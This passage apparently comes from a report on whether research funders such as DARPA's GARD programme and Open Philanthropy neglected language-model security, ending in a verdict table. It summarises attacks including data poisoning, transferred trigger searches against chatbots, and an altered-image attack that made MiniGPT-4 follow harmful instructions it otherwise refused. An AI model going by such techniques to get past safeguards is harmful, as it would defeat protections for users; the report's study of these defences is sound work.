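The poisoning study shows how much can depend on one neglected tool. One free program accounted for 77% of the requests that Carlini and colleagues recorded, and it did not check whether pictures had changed. They wrote the missing check and gave it to the program's developers. A small grant for maintaining such software might have protected more people than another paper on poisoned classifiers. But we can't say that funders neglected maintenance in general, because there is too little evidence about what happened to GARD's tools.

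### What image research gave to language models

Grants for image research may have helped protect language models anyway, by training people and producing methods that researchers later used on text. If that happened on a large scale, funders neglected language models less than their choice of topics suggests.

Attack methods did carry over. Wallace and colleagues based their triggers on a 2017 discovery that a single perturbation can mislead a classifier on many pictures, and Kolter's team later used a similar search against chatbots. Other researchers barely had to change the old methods. Mozes and colleagues describe an attack on MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model refused harmful instructions when they came with an ordinary picture but followed them when researchers had altered the picture using the many-step attack of Mądry and colleagues.

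Kolter, Carlini and Tramèr had all worked on image classifiers before testing language models, and they brought an understanding of how weak tests make bad defences look good. Students could also learn this lesson on image classifiers and apply it to chatbots. Image classifiers were convenient for learning because experiments needed little compute and everybody could agree on whether an answer was wrong.

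Defences carried over less well from images to language models. Adversarial training was the most successful defence for images, but by 2025 Open Philanthropy was looking for alternatives to it for language models. Image research also gave researchers limited preparation for jailbreaks and prompt injections, many of which depend on a person's skill with words. Mozes and colleagues note that these attacks need much more human involvement than earlier ones.

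Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers spent much of the past decade improving scores while neglecting rigorous tests, and that work on language models risks repeating the mistake with worse consequences. One of them, Stephen Casper, had led an Open Philanthropy project on latent adversarial training, so the criticism came partly from researchers whom funders had supported.

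Acknowledgements are partial evidence of whether the money itself carried over. Wallace and colleagues state that a DARPA award supported one of them, Shi Feng of the University of Maryland. The award's number dates it to fiscal 2015, so it was not part of GARD. DARPA was therefore paying a researcher who studied attacks on text in the same year that it made text optional in GARD. The acknowledgement does not show that DARPA had asked for this work or that the paper depended on the award.

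The same limits apply to the early language-model papers from the groups of Tom Goldstein at Maryland and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. The dates are consistent with grant support, since Goldstein's GARD agreement ran until May 2024 and Kolter's three-year grant from Open Philanthropy probably began in 2021. If one of Goldstein's papers cites agreement HR00112020007, GARD money supported at least one of its authors. A robustness grant may also have paid for a student's time on one of Kolter's papers if it names Open Philanthropy. Neither acknowledgment would prove that years of funded work on images had made the paper possible. Proving that would require knowing what the students had worked on before and whether similar groups without such grants moved to language models more slowly.

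Wallace and colleagues' paper weakens the argument that funders had to start with images. The team borrowed ideas from image research but worked directly on text in 2019, with ordinary public grants. Funders could have supported more groups like theirs while still paying for some image research. Image research helped substantially with attacks and testing on text but much less with defences, so it reduced the harm of neglecting text without eliminating it.

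### Verdicts

The table applies the four tests to the main funders discussed above, judging each topic by the years in which they made their choices.

| Topic | Excluded or barely funded? | Gap left open? | Proved to matter? | Foreseeable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and language models | Largely, until about 2022 | Mostly | Yes | Partly in 2019, clearly by 2021 | Neglected |
| Changes not limited to small perturbations | No, but key studies got little | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly neglected, mainly by researchers |
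| Attackers with realistic means | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly neglected |
| Whole systems that contain a model | Excluded from GARD | Mostly, until 2025 | Yes | Yes | Neglected |
| Poisoning of web-scale data | Poisoning funded, delivery of the poison barely | Until 2023 | Cheap and practical, no known use | Yes | Partly neglected |
| Audio and video | No | Partly | Little evidence | Uncertain | Not neglected |
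| Attack research | Excluded from GARD only | No | Yes | Yes | Not neglected |
| Upkeep of shared tools | Funded during GARD | Unclear | In some cases | Yes | Unproven |
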